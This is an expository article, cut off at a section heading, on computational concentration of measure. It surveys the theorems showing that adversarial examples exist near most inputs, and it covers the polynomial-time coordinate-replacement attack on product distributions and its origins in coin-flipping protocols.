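# Computational concentration of measure and polynomial-time adversarial attacks

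## Adversarial perturbations, concentration of measure and bounded attackers

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Computational concentration of measure, a subject in theoretical computer science, is the study of whether an algorithm can find a nearby point of that set in a reasonable time. Researchers took up the question in 2018 because of its bearing on machine learning. If the set consists of the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, a nearby point in it is an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the classifier mislabels.

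A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm produces h from a training set of m labelled examples. The true labelling is a function c, and the error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a random input x.

In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes a test input x into a nearby x′ that the classifier gets wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the m training examples so that the learning algorithm returns a worse classifier, or one that fails on a particular input the attacker chose. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) analyzes both attacks with the same mathematics. A test input is a point with n coordinates, and a training set is a point with m coordinates, each of which is a labelled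 example. In both cases, the attacker wants to move the point into a bad set while changing few coordinates.

### What counts as an adversarial example

When an attacker turns x into x′, whether the attack has succeeded depends on what the new prediction h(x′) is compared with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identified three different comparisons in the literature.

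| Definition | The attack succeeds when | h(x′) is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the true label of the altered input |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the classifier's earlier prediction |
| Corrupted input | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original input |

The first definition takes its name from the error region, the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree.

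For photographs, the choice of definition rarely matters. A small alteration almost never changes what a picture shows, so c(x′) = c(x), which is enough to make the error-region and corrupted-input definitions agree. If the classifier also labelled the original correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), the prediction-change definition agrees with them too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that both conditions approximately hold in practice for accurate classifiers, making the three definitions nearly equivalent.

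In other problems the definitions disagree. For example, a classifier might compute the parity of a bit string (whether the number of ones is odd or even) without ever making a mistake. Flipping any single bit changes both the true label and the classifier's output, so every string has an adversarial example one flip away under the prediction-change and corrupted-input definitions. No string has one under the error-region definition, because the classifier makes no errors.

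Diochnos and colleagues give an example where the discrepancy is reversed. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list equals 1. Suppose the classifier's list has 100 bits and the true rule's list has 5. On a random string, about 50 of the classifier's 100 bits are 0, and its output stays at 0 until all of them become 1, so their formula gives an average distance to a prediction change of about 50 flips. An attacker can cause an error with at most six flips by setting the true rule's five bits to 1 and, if necessary, flipping one more bit to keep the classifier's output at 0. Measuring robustness by prediction change would therefore overstate this classifier's robustness by a factor of eight or more.

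Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default because only it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x′. The error region is a set S with some probability ε, the initial error, so a theorem about every set of probability ε applies to every classifier with error ε, whatever its architecture or training. Such theorems do not cover a perfect classifier, because its error region is empty, but some of the 2018 existence proofs use prediction change and cover perfect classifiers as well.

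### Distance and concentration

A metric probability space is a set of points with a distance between them and a probability distribution over them. The distance defines "nearby", and the distribution defines "almost every". The simplest high-dimensional distributions are product distributions, whose coordinates are independent. Ten thousand coin flips follow a product distribution, but the pixels of a photograph do not, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

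Three distances recur in this literature. The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates in which two points differ, however large the differences. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. An attacker who blackens ten pixels of an image changes it by a Hamming distance of 10, while one who brightens every pixel imperceptibly makes the largest possible change in Hamming distance but a small change in ℓ2. On bit strings, the ℓ1 distance equals the Hamming distance and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the Hamming distance, but in general a bound for one distance becomes weaker when converted to another.

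Concentration of measure began, as Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, recount, as a consequence of the isoperimetric inequality on the high-dimensional sphere, and Vitali Milman made it widely known as a subject of its own in the 1970s. (An isoperimetric inequality identifies the sets that grow least when one adds a margin around them.) To state it exactly, write S_b for the b-expansion of a set S, meaning all points within distance b of S, and μ for the probability distribution. The concentration function of the space is

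α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ 1/2 }.

In words, α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least 1/2 after the set is expanded by b. A space is concentrated when α(b) is tiny for b that is small compared with the typical distance between two points.

A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which this happens at a Gaussian rate. There are constants k₁ and k₂ such that

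α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n)

in the n-th space. This form presupposes distances scaled so that two typical points lie about 1 apart, and an expansion of order 1/√n then covers nearly everything. Raw Hamming distance has a different scale, because two random bit strings differ in about n/2 places. In those units the exponent becomes −k₂ · b²/n and the expansion needed is of order √n. The two statements agree: in both, the distance needed is about a 1/√n fraction of the typical one, and it shrinks relative to the space as the dimension grows.

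Mahloujifar and colleagues list many normal Lévy families, including the unit sphere, the unit cube and Gaussian distributions under Euclidean distance, and the permutations of n objects and all product distributions under Hamming distance. Product distributions matter most for the algorithms because an attacker can treat their coordinates one at a time.

The concentration function concerns sets of probability one half, and a useful classifier errs much less often than that. For product distributions the bound extends to small sets. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, state it in this form: if S has probability at least ε, then all but a fraction δ of the points lie within

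O(√(n · ln(1/(εδ))))

coordinate changes of S. The letter O hides a constant factor, which for this bound can be 1. Mahloujifar and colleagues quote a version due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, in which S_b has probability at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/ε. Setting the subtracted term equal to δ and solving for b gives √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) exactly.

Zhao gives the following proof for bit strings in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, and the same steps work for any product distribution. Let D be the Hamming distance from a random point to S. Changing one coordinate of the point changes D by at most 1. The n coordinates are independent, so by the bounded differences inequality (also called McDiarmid's inequality), the probability that D falls t or more below its average is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for t or more above. D equals 0 whenever the point is in S, which happens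 with probability at least ε. The average of D is therefore at most √(n · ln(1/ε)/2), since a larger average would make the probability of D = 0 less than ε. D exceeds its average by more than √(n · ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. All but a fraction δ of the points are therefore within the sum of these two distances from S, and that sum is at most √(n · ln(1/(εδ))).

Because ε and δ enter only through a logarithm, the bound on the number of coordinate changes needed to reach an error grows very slowly as a classifier becomes more accurate. With n = 10,000, the bound is 303 changes when ε = δ = 1/100 and 429 when both are 1/10,000. A hundredfold improvement in accuracy, together with a hundredfold stricter demand on the attacker, therefore raises the bound by only 126 coordinates.

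### Ten thousand fair bits

For example, suppose a classifier's inputs are strings of 10,000 fair random bits, and it errs exactly on the set S of strings with at least 5,083 ones. The number of ones has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so S begins 1.65 standard deviations above the mean and contains about 5% of all strings. The classifier is therefore right about 95% of the time.

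A string with exactly 5,000 ones is 83 flips from S, because it enters S once 83 of its zeros become ones. About half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, so about half lie within 83 flips of S. Allowing another 100 flips includes every string with at least 4,900 ones, which is two standard deviations below the average, so about 98% of all strings lie within 183 flips of S. Those 183 flips change fewer than 2% of a string's positions, while two random strings differ in about half of them.

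S is the least favourable set of its size for the attacker. It consists of all strings within 4,917 flips of the all-ones string, so it is a ball in Hamming distance, and Harper proved in 1966 that such balls expand the least among sets of bit strings of a given size. Any other set with at least as many strings therefore also comes within 183 flips of at least 98% of the cube. The general bound for product distributions, which does not use the fact that the coordinates are bits, gives 263 changes for the same coverage.

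Diochnos and colleagues caution that proofs of this kind, such as those for bit strings, do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. For the distributions they do cover, the conclusion holds however the classifier is designed, because the geometry constrains every error region of that size equally.

### Attackers with limited computing power

These results concern only the existence of adversarial examples, because the definitions of adversarial risk require only that some misclassified x′ lie near x. Diochnos and colleagues note that finding such an x′ may still be computationally infeasible.

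In the example above, finding a nearby string in S is easy because S has a simple description and the attacker can turn zeros into ones. Without that description, the obvious methods fail. If the attacker starts from a string with 5,000 ones and flips 183 positions at random, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The number of ones typically changes by about 13, but the attacker needs a gain of 83, so fewer than one attempt in a billion succeeds. Trying every string within 183 flips is also infeasible, because there are more than 10³⁹⁰ of them.

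Theorists consider an algorithm feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. A computationally bounded attacker is restricted to polynomial time. This rules out exhaustive search over all strings within about √n flips, because the number of steps grows faster than every fixed power. The standard is generous, since it allows an algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps, which no one could run for n = 10,000. However, cryptography uses the same standard, and it does not depend on the speed of any particular machine.

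The attacker's access to the classifier also matters. In the black-box setting, the attacker can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot inspect the classifier's code or parameters. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), the attacker may query the classifier h and the true labelling c and may draw fresh random inputs. The attacker can compare h(x) with c(x) to determine whether x is in the error region S, which amounts to having a membership oracle for S. An attack that needs only this access works against every classifier with the same initial error, and keeping the parameters secret does not prevent it.

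The last restriction is that ε must be non-negligible, which in cryptography means at least 1/n^k for some fixed k, for example 1/n or 1/n³. An attacker who draws random points needs about 1/ε of them to see one member of S, and this number is polynomial in n when ε is non-negligible. If ε is exp(−√n), the number grows faster than any polynomial, and a bounded attacker who relies on sampling would very likely never see an error. Concentration still applies to sets this small. For n = 10,000, exp(−√n) is about 10⁻⁴³, yet 98% of all points lie within roughly 1,020 coordinate changes of any set with that probability. Existence proofs therefore apply to much smaller error regions than an efficient search that begins by sampling can be expected to find.

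A space is computationally concentrated if a polynomial-time algorithm, given a random point x, a membership oracle for S and a sampler for the distribution, can return a point of S within a small distance b of x with probability at least 1 − δ. The task resembles nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a query, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out two differences. The set S may be far too large to store, so the algorithm can access it only through the oracle. But the algorithm need not find the closest point to each x, as long as its distances are small on average.

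A defender would benefit if a classifier's errors existed but were too hard for an attacker to find. Modern encryption is secure for a similar reason, since a key that opens the message exists but is hard to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether classifiers could be protected in the same way, with errors near almost every input that no polynomial-time attacker could find. In the same year, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn studied a separate question, whether a learner with limited computing power can find a robust classifier when one exists.

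Concentration of measure does not settle whether a polynomial-time attacker can find an adversarial perturbation. The proof above bounds the distance from x to S but does not show which coordinates to change. An attacker needs that information, and for product distributions under Hamming distance, new algorithms provided it, the first in late 2018 and a stronger one in 2019.

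## 2018: proofs that small adversarial perturbations exist

In 2018, several groups proved that adversarial examples must lie close to most inputs, each under different assumptions about the input distribution. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for uniform bit strings. Three other groups used isoperimetric inequalities for spheres, Gaussian distributions and the unit cube, and a fourth gave a single argument covering every concentrated space.

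### Isoperimetric proofs for particular distributions

The earliest of these proofs, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, concerns an artificial task. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. In 500 dimensions, a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The team then searched for errors by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a point a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss and puts it back on its sphere. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random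 points was 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how such rare errors can be so close. If a classifier errs on a fraction ε of the inner sphere, with ε at most 1/2, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n,

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The proof relies on an isoperimetric theorem from 1977. Among all sets of probability ε, the one with the greatest average distance from a random point is a cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so most of the sphere lies near the equator, and a cap containing 1% of the sphere begins only 2.33/√n away from it. For n = 500, that distance is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

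The theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples when trained on unlimited data. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random tests, but more than 300 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were too long or too short for perfect separation.

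The paper is cautious about extending the result to real images. It constructs a set that contains 1% of the images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and has an average distance of 6.59 from an image. A network trained on the same data had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3, so the error rate alone did not force the errors to be that close.

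Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the artificial task with an assumption about how images arise. They suppose that a generative model g turns a vector z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image, and that g is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t, for some constant L. If the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images, then the fraction of images whose predicted label changes under some perturbation of size at most b is at least

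1 − √(π/2) · exp(−b²/(2L²)).

For b = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average norm equals that of z, about √d, a perturbation of size 2L is small compared with the images whenever L is much smaller than √d.

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the vectors z. If a set of these vectors has probability Φ(a), the set of points within distance t of it has probability at least Φ(a + t). Consider all z whose images receive any label other than "cat". This set has probability at least 1/2, so all but a small fraction of the z whose images are labelled "cat" lie within b/L of it. A step of length b/L in z changes the image by at most b, so almost every "cat" image has a differently labelled image within b. Repeating this for every label gives the theorem.

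Because Fawzi and colleagues count any change of prediction as a success, their theorem covers perfect classifiers too. The altered image is also an output of g, so the attack works without leaving the distribution of images. They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share adversarial perturbations. The bound above falls by at most twice the probability of disagreement when it is applied to the fraction of images on which one perturbation changes both predictions.

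In their experiments on photographs of house numbers, with a trained generator and d = 100, the theorem implies that a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 36% of the typical image norm. For the networks they tested, the corresponding figure was about 3% when the altered image had to be an output of g, and 0.4% to 1.4% without that restriction. The theorem therefore allows classifiers at least ten times as robust as these networks.

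### The unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that an image with n values is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Their assumption concerns how densely a class can be packed. Let U be the largest value of the class's probability density on the cube, and suppose that the classifier assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube's volume. Draw a random x from the class. With probability at least

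1 − U · exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

the classifier either gets x wrong already or assigns a different label to some point within ℓ2 distance r of x. (The published theorem has 2πr² in the exponent because of a slip in a tail estimate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the correct form, given here.) Like the result for smooth generators, this theorem covers perfect classifiers.

The proof applies Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector, which gives a uniform random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Expanding a set in the cube by r therefore has at least the effect of expanding the corresponding Gaussian set by √(2π)·r. The points that the classifier gives other labels fill at least half of the cube, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·r) of the volume lies farther than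 r from them. By the standard Gaussian tail bound, this volume is at most exp(−πr²)/(2πr). Since the class's density is at most U, the probability that x lies farther than r from those points is at most U times this volume.

For U = 1 and r = 2, the failure term is exp(−4π)/(4π), or about 3 in 10 million. The dimension n does not appear in the bound, although typical distances in the cube grow with n. Two random points are about √(n/6) apart, which is 23 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image (n = 3,072) and 158 for a 224 by 224 one. A perturbation of length 2 is about 9% of the first distance and just over 1% of the second.

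The theorem's weakness is its dependence on U, which equals 1 only when the class is spread evenly over the cube, in which case its members look like random static. If a class were instead uniform over the images whose pixel values all lie between 1/4 and 3/4, U would be 2ⁿ. For n = 3,072, the bound would then give no information until r exceeded 26, which is more than the typical distance between two points in the cube. The theorem is informative only for classes far less tightly packed than this, and the image classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured in 2026 appear to be too tightly packed.

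Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone does not make a problem vulnerable. If every pixel of an image becomes a block of k × k identical pixels, the dimension rises by a factor of k². The perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier and the norm of the image both rise by a factor of k, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same.

### One proof for every concentrated space

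Each of these proofs needs an isoperimetric inequality for its own space. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an upper bound on the concentration function α is enough. Using the error-region definition, they expand the error region S until it covers half the space, then expand that half until it covers nearly all of the space.

For the first step, let ε be the probability of S and choose b₁ so that α(b₁) < ε. Then S expanded by b₁ has probability greater than 1/2. To prove this, suppose it does not. Then the set T of all points farther than b₁ from S has probability at least 1/2. The concentration function applies to every set that large, so T expanded by b₁ has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε. Since S has probability ε, S and the expanded T have probabilities that add up to more than 1, so they must overlap. Some point of S is therefore within b₁ of a point of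 T, which contradicts the definition of T.

The second step uses the concentration function directly. Let b₂ satisfy α(b₂) ≤ δ. The expanded error region from the first step has probability greater than 1/2, so expanding it by a further b₂ gives a set of probability at least 1 − α(b₂) ≥ 1 − δ. Every point of this set is within b₁ + b₂ of S by the triangle inequality, so all but a fraction δ of inputs have an error within distance b₁ + b₂.

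In a normal Lévy family, where α(b) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂·b²·n), solving for the two distances shows that any budget b greater than

√(ln(k₁/ε)/(k₂·n)) + √(ln(k₁/δ)/(k₂·n))

is enough. The first root is the cost of reaching half the space from a small error region, and the second is the cost of covering the remainder. For fixed ε and δ, both shrink like 1/√n.

The more general argument gives worse constants. For the unit sphere, Shafahi and colleagues quote a bound with k₁ ≈ 0.63 and k₂ ≈ 1/2. With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1/100, each step then needs a distance of 0.029, for a total of 0.058. Working with caps directly gives about 0.047, so the two-step argument's distance is about a quarter larger in this example. But the two-step argument also applies to spaces such as the permutations of n objects, without requiring us to know which sets expand the least. Mahloujifar and colleagues also used concentration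 to prove that poisoning attacks exist.

### Accuracy, noise and random networks

Later work changed the assumptions in three directions. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumed that each class satisfies a transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn the class's distribution into another one, in terms of the relative entropy between the two. Gaussian distributions satisfy it, as do uniform distributions on spheres. The inequality contains a noise level σ, which for a Gaussian class with independent coordinates is the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the classifier's error on the class is ε, greater than zero, then for any radius r above r₀ = σ·√(2·ln(1/ε)), its accuracy under attack is at most

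exp(−(r − r₀)²/(2σ²)).

If the error is 1%, r₀ ≈ 3σ, and an attack with r = 6σ reduces accuracy to at most about 1.2%. A typical point of a Gaussian class in 10,000 dimensions lies 100σ from the centre, so 6σ is small by comparison. Lowering the error to one in a million raises r₀ only to 5.3σ.

In this theorem, greater accuracy permits slightly greater robustness. Dohmatob contrasts it with an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which accuracy and robustness conflict. One feature of the input matches the label 70% of the time, and many others are each weakly related to the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker can mislead it by shifting each of them slightly. In this example, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy has at most 2.3% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70% of the time, and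 the same small shifts do not affect it.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided assumptions about the distribution of images by studying noise they added themselves. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image produces noisy copies that follow a Gaussian distribution, whatever the image shows. Suppose the noise does not change the true label and the classifier errs on a fraction ε of the copies, with ε below 1/2. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). With σ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.23. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far.

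The theorem applies only to noisy copies of an image. For a linear classifier, the same formula gives the exact distance from the original image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that it also predicted this distance fairly well for neural networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On noisy copies, the five networks they tested came close to the isoperimetric limit. This limit depends on the error rate under noise, so a network this close to it cannot become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors on them.

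*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) fixes the input and makes the network random. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of its input, and each position holds a vector of d numbers, called channels. If the distribution of the random weights does not change under rotation, then applying the same rotation to the vector at every position does not change the distribution of outputs. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), then negating the input reverses the sign of the output, and when d is even, negation is itself a rotation. At least half of all rotations of the input therefore give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less. Concentration of measure on the group of rotations then implies that a small rotation usually changes the sign of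 the output.

For any number τ, the probability is at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) that either the output is exactly zero or some perturbation no larger than τ/√(d − 2) times the input's norm changes the output's sign. An ordinary fully connected network has a single position, so d is the whole input dimension. With d = 10,000 and τ = 12, a perturbation of 12% of the norm is enough with probability 98%. But a colour image has only three channels, so the bound is vacuous for a convolutional network that reads pixels directly. Daniely also proved a version for constant-depth networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

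### Why the proofs give no search procedure

None of these proofs gives an attacker a way to find an adversarial example for a particular input x. The first step of the two-step proof shows that two sets overlap because their probabilities add up to more than 1, but it does not identify a point in the overlap. The second step relies on α, which describes the volume of expanded sets and does not give the direction from x to S. The isoperimetric proofs have the same limitation because they compare the error region with a cap or half-space of equal probability, without using the region's location.

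Stepping in a random direction works no better than flipping random bits did for the 10,000-bit strings. In the linear example with 3,072 dimensions, the nearest error is 0.23 away, but a random step of that length typically moves the image only about 0.004 toward or away from the errors.

In practice, gradient descent often finds the direction, as it did for the concentric spheres, but it requires knowledge of the network and isn't guaranteed to work in general. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method that worked for every network would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Efficient attacks may still exist, because an attack doesn't have to find the nearest error. Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless list computational hardness among the possible ways around their theorem. A classifier might be so flat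 around each input that its gradient is no use to an attacker, or it might be too hard for an attacker to analyze.

More is known about random networks. Daniely gives no algorithm, but earlier work proved that gradient descent finds the perturbation in fully connected random networks, in some cases in a single step. Those proofs depend on the weights being random, and a defender who designs the classifier does not have to use random weights.

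## Late 2018: the first polynomial-time attack on product distributions

In November 2018, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a polynomial-time method for finding a nearby error under Hamming distance for any product distribution. The attacker goes through the n coordinates of x in order, deciding whether to keep or replace each value. If the error region's probability stays fixed as n grows, for example at 5%, the attacker replaces at most a constant multiple of √n coordinates on average and almost always ends at an error.

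### Partial expectations

After the attacker has chosen the first i coordinates of the new point x′, the partial expectation pᵢ is the probability that x′ ends up in S if the other n − i coordinates are drawn at random. It starts at p₀ = ε, the probability of S, and ends at pₙ, which is 1 if x′ is in S and 0 if it is not. The attacker therefore needs to raise the partial expectation from ε to 1.

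In the example of 10,000 fair bits, where S is the set of strings with at least 5,083 ones, the partial expectation starts at 4.95%. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the expectation to 5.05%, and setting the bit to 0 lowers the expectation to 4.85%. These two values average to the starting value. Likewise, for every product distribution, the average of pᵢ over a random value of coordinate i is pᵢ₋₁, so at least one value of the coordinate does not lower the partial expectation.

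An attacker with no description of S can still estimate partial expectations. The attacker repeatedly fills in the remaining coordinates with random values, asks the membership oracle whether each completed point is in S, and uses the fraction in S as the estimate. By Chernoff's inequality, keeping the error below γ takes on the order of 1/γ² completions, times a logarithmic factor. An accuracy of 1/n or 1/n² is therefore achievable in polynomial time.

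Random completions land in S with probability pᵢ, whereas randomly flipped copies of x almost never do. As long as pᵢ is not tiny, the attacker sees completions both inside and outside S often enough to measure how much a single coordinate matters.

### Choosing which coordinates to replace

The attack has one main parameter, a threshold λ. When the attacker reaches coordinate i, the earlier coordinates of x′ are already settled, and xᵢ is the value that the original input has there. The attacker then applies these rules:

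1. If some value would raise the partial expectation by at least λ, use the value that raises it most, whatever xᵢ is.
2. If no value would raise it that much, but xᵢ would lower it by at least λ, replace xᵢ with the value that gives the highest partial expectation.
3. If neither condition holds, keep xᵢ.

We can call the first of these the gain rule and the second the loss rule. Both depend only on the coordinates up to and including xᵢ, so the attack is online. This allows Mahloujifar and Mahmoody to use the same algorithm to poison training data as they arrive. An attacker who alters a test input does not need an online attack, because all of x is available from the start.

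For the 10,000 fair bits, the theorem below sets λ at about 0.00011 when the attacker accepts a failure rate of 1%. Setting the first bit to 1 can raise the partial expectation by 0.001, which is nine times λ, so the attacker sets it to 1 under the gain rule. The attacker does the same for roughly the first 430 bits. By then the partial expectation is above 99%, and one more forced 1 would add less than λ. About half of the 430 bits were already 1, so the attacker has made about 215 changes. After that, the attacker forces a 1 only when later zeros have lowered the partial expectation enough for that to gain λ again. The attacker does not need to know that S consists of strings with many ones, because the oracle's answers show that ones help.

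The gain rule ignores xᵢ, even though xᵢ may be nearly as good as the best value. *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) changes the attack so that it always checks the drawn value before deciding. This simplifies the description and tightens the bounds.

### The coin-tossing attack behind it

The idea comes from research on collective coin flipping, in which n parties try to produce a random bit even though some of them may cheat. Each party broadcasts a random message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into a 0 or a 1. An adversary can corrupt some of the parties and choose their messages. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced the problem in 1985. They showed that a majority vote over n random bits withstands on the order of √n corruptions and conjectured that no protocol does better. *A Lower Bound for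 Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols* (Kalai, Komargodski and Raz, 2018) proved the conjecture, up to logarithmic factors, for protocols in which each party sends a single message of any length.

For classifiers, each party corresponds to a coordinate, its message to the coordinate's value, and the outcome 1 to a point in S. Corrupting √n parties to force a 1 is therefore the same task as changing √n coordinates to reach an error.

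When every message is one fair bit, the attack of Kalai and colleagues is simple. Before each party speaks, the adversary computes how far the next bit could move the expected outcome, and corrupts the party if that distance is more than about 1/(√n·log² n). The adversary does not have to see the bit first, because a fair bit's two values move the expectation by equal amounts in opposite directions. If one value would move it far against the adversary, the other would move it equally far in the adversary's favor.

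Longer messages lack this symmetry, so Kalai and colleagues used a different attack for them. It has two drawbacks for someone attacking a classifier, the first of which is its running time. The attack works backwards through the tree of all possible message sequences, from the finished sequences to the empty one. At each node, it computes the expected outcome if the adversary keeps attacking, together with a penalty for future corruptions. Even with one-bit messages, 10,000 parties can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Sampling random completions is not an obvious shortcut, because the values also depend on the adversary's later decisions. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, call this recursive attack "inherently inefficient".

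The other drawback is that the adversary cannot choose the direction. Kalai and colleagues define one adversary that pushes the outcome toward 0 and another that pushes it toward 1, and they prove only that at least one of the two succeeds. An attack on a classifier needs the outcome to be 1, which represents an error. If only the adversary that pushes toward 0 succeeded, it would move inputs out of the error region and make the classifier more accurate.

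This limitation is unavoidable for adversaries who choose whom to corrupt before seeing the message. Haitner and Karidi-Heller give an example in which each of n parties sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the outcome is 1 only if every message is 1. Without interference, this happens with probability about 1/e, or 37%. An adversary can force a 0 by corrupting a single party, but one who corrupts half of the parties to get a 1 still succeeds at most about 61% of the time, because the other half may still send a 0.

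An adversary who sees each message before deciding whether to corrupt it can force an output of 1 by replacing every 0. This takes one corruption on average, because on average only one party sends a 0. For n = 10,000, setting a coordinate to 1 never raises the partial expectation by more than about 0.0001, which is below the threshold, so the gain rule never applies. A drawn 0 would reduce the partial expectation from at least 0.37 to 0, so the loss rule replaces it.

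Goldwasser, Kalai and Park introduced this more powerful adversary in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015) and called it "strong adaptive". It is a demanding assumption in a protocol, where the adversary must intercept a message and alter it before the others receive it. An evasion attack meets this assumption automatically, because the attacker already holds the input. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could therefore start from the efficient attack on fair bits, add the loss rule, and obtain an attack that works for any kind of coordinate and always pushes toward S.

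### Why the attack reaches the target set

The proof is easiest to follow if the attacker knows every partial expectation exactly. The final value pₙ equals ε plus the changes that the n coordinates make to the partial expectation. When one of the two rules applies at a coordinate, the attacker uses the best available value, so the change is never negative. The attack can therefore fail, with pₙ = 0, only if the changes at the coordinates the attacker does not change add up to −ε or less.

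Azuma's inequality bounds the probability of this. It resembles the bounded differences inequality but allows each term of a sum to depend on the earlier terms. Suppose that n terms each have absolute value at most λ, and that each has an average of at least zero given the terms before it. Then the probability that their sum is −s or less is at most

exp(−s²/(2nλ²)).

To apply the inequality, let the i-th term be the change in the partial expectation if the attacker keeps xᵢ, and zero if one of the rules applies. The terms have absolute value at most λ because a rule applies whenever a larger increase is possible or a larger decrease has occurred. Their averages are at least zero because the change in the partial expectation averages exactly zero over a random xᵢ, and the loss rule removes only negative changes from that average.

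This step needs the coordinates to be independent. Under a product distribution, xᵢ is a fresh random draw whatever the attacker did to the earlier coordinates. Neighboring pixels in a photograph, however, depend on each other. If the attacker changes a pixel from dark to bright, the next pixel of the original is still likely to be dark, whereas the altered image would naturally continue with a bright one. The changes at unaltered pixels could then have a negative average, and the argument would fail.

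Setting s = ε, the attack fails with probability at most exp(−ε²/(2nλ²)). This equals δ when

λ = ε/√(2n·ln(1/δ)).

The threshold is of order 1/√n because the small changes partly cancel. A sum of n independent changes of size λ typically has size λ√n, and this must be well below ε for the attack to be safe.

It remains to count the replacements. When the gain rule applies, the partial expectation rises by at least λ. At any other coordinate, keeping xᵢ would change the partial expectation by zero on average. Each time the loss rule applies there, it substitutes a change of zero or more for a fall of at least λ, which is an improvement of at least λ. At every coordinate, then, the average rise in the partial expectation is at least λ times the probability of a replacement. Adding these up over all the coordinates, the total average rise is at least λ times the average number of replacements.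 But the partial expectation starts at ε and cannot exceed 1, so the average number of replacements is at most

(1 − ε)/λ.

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 1/607, and the attacker makes at most about 303 replacements on average.

### The theorem for estimated values

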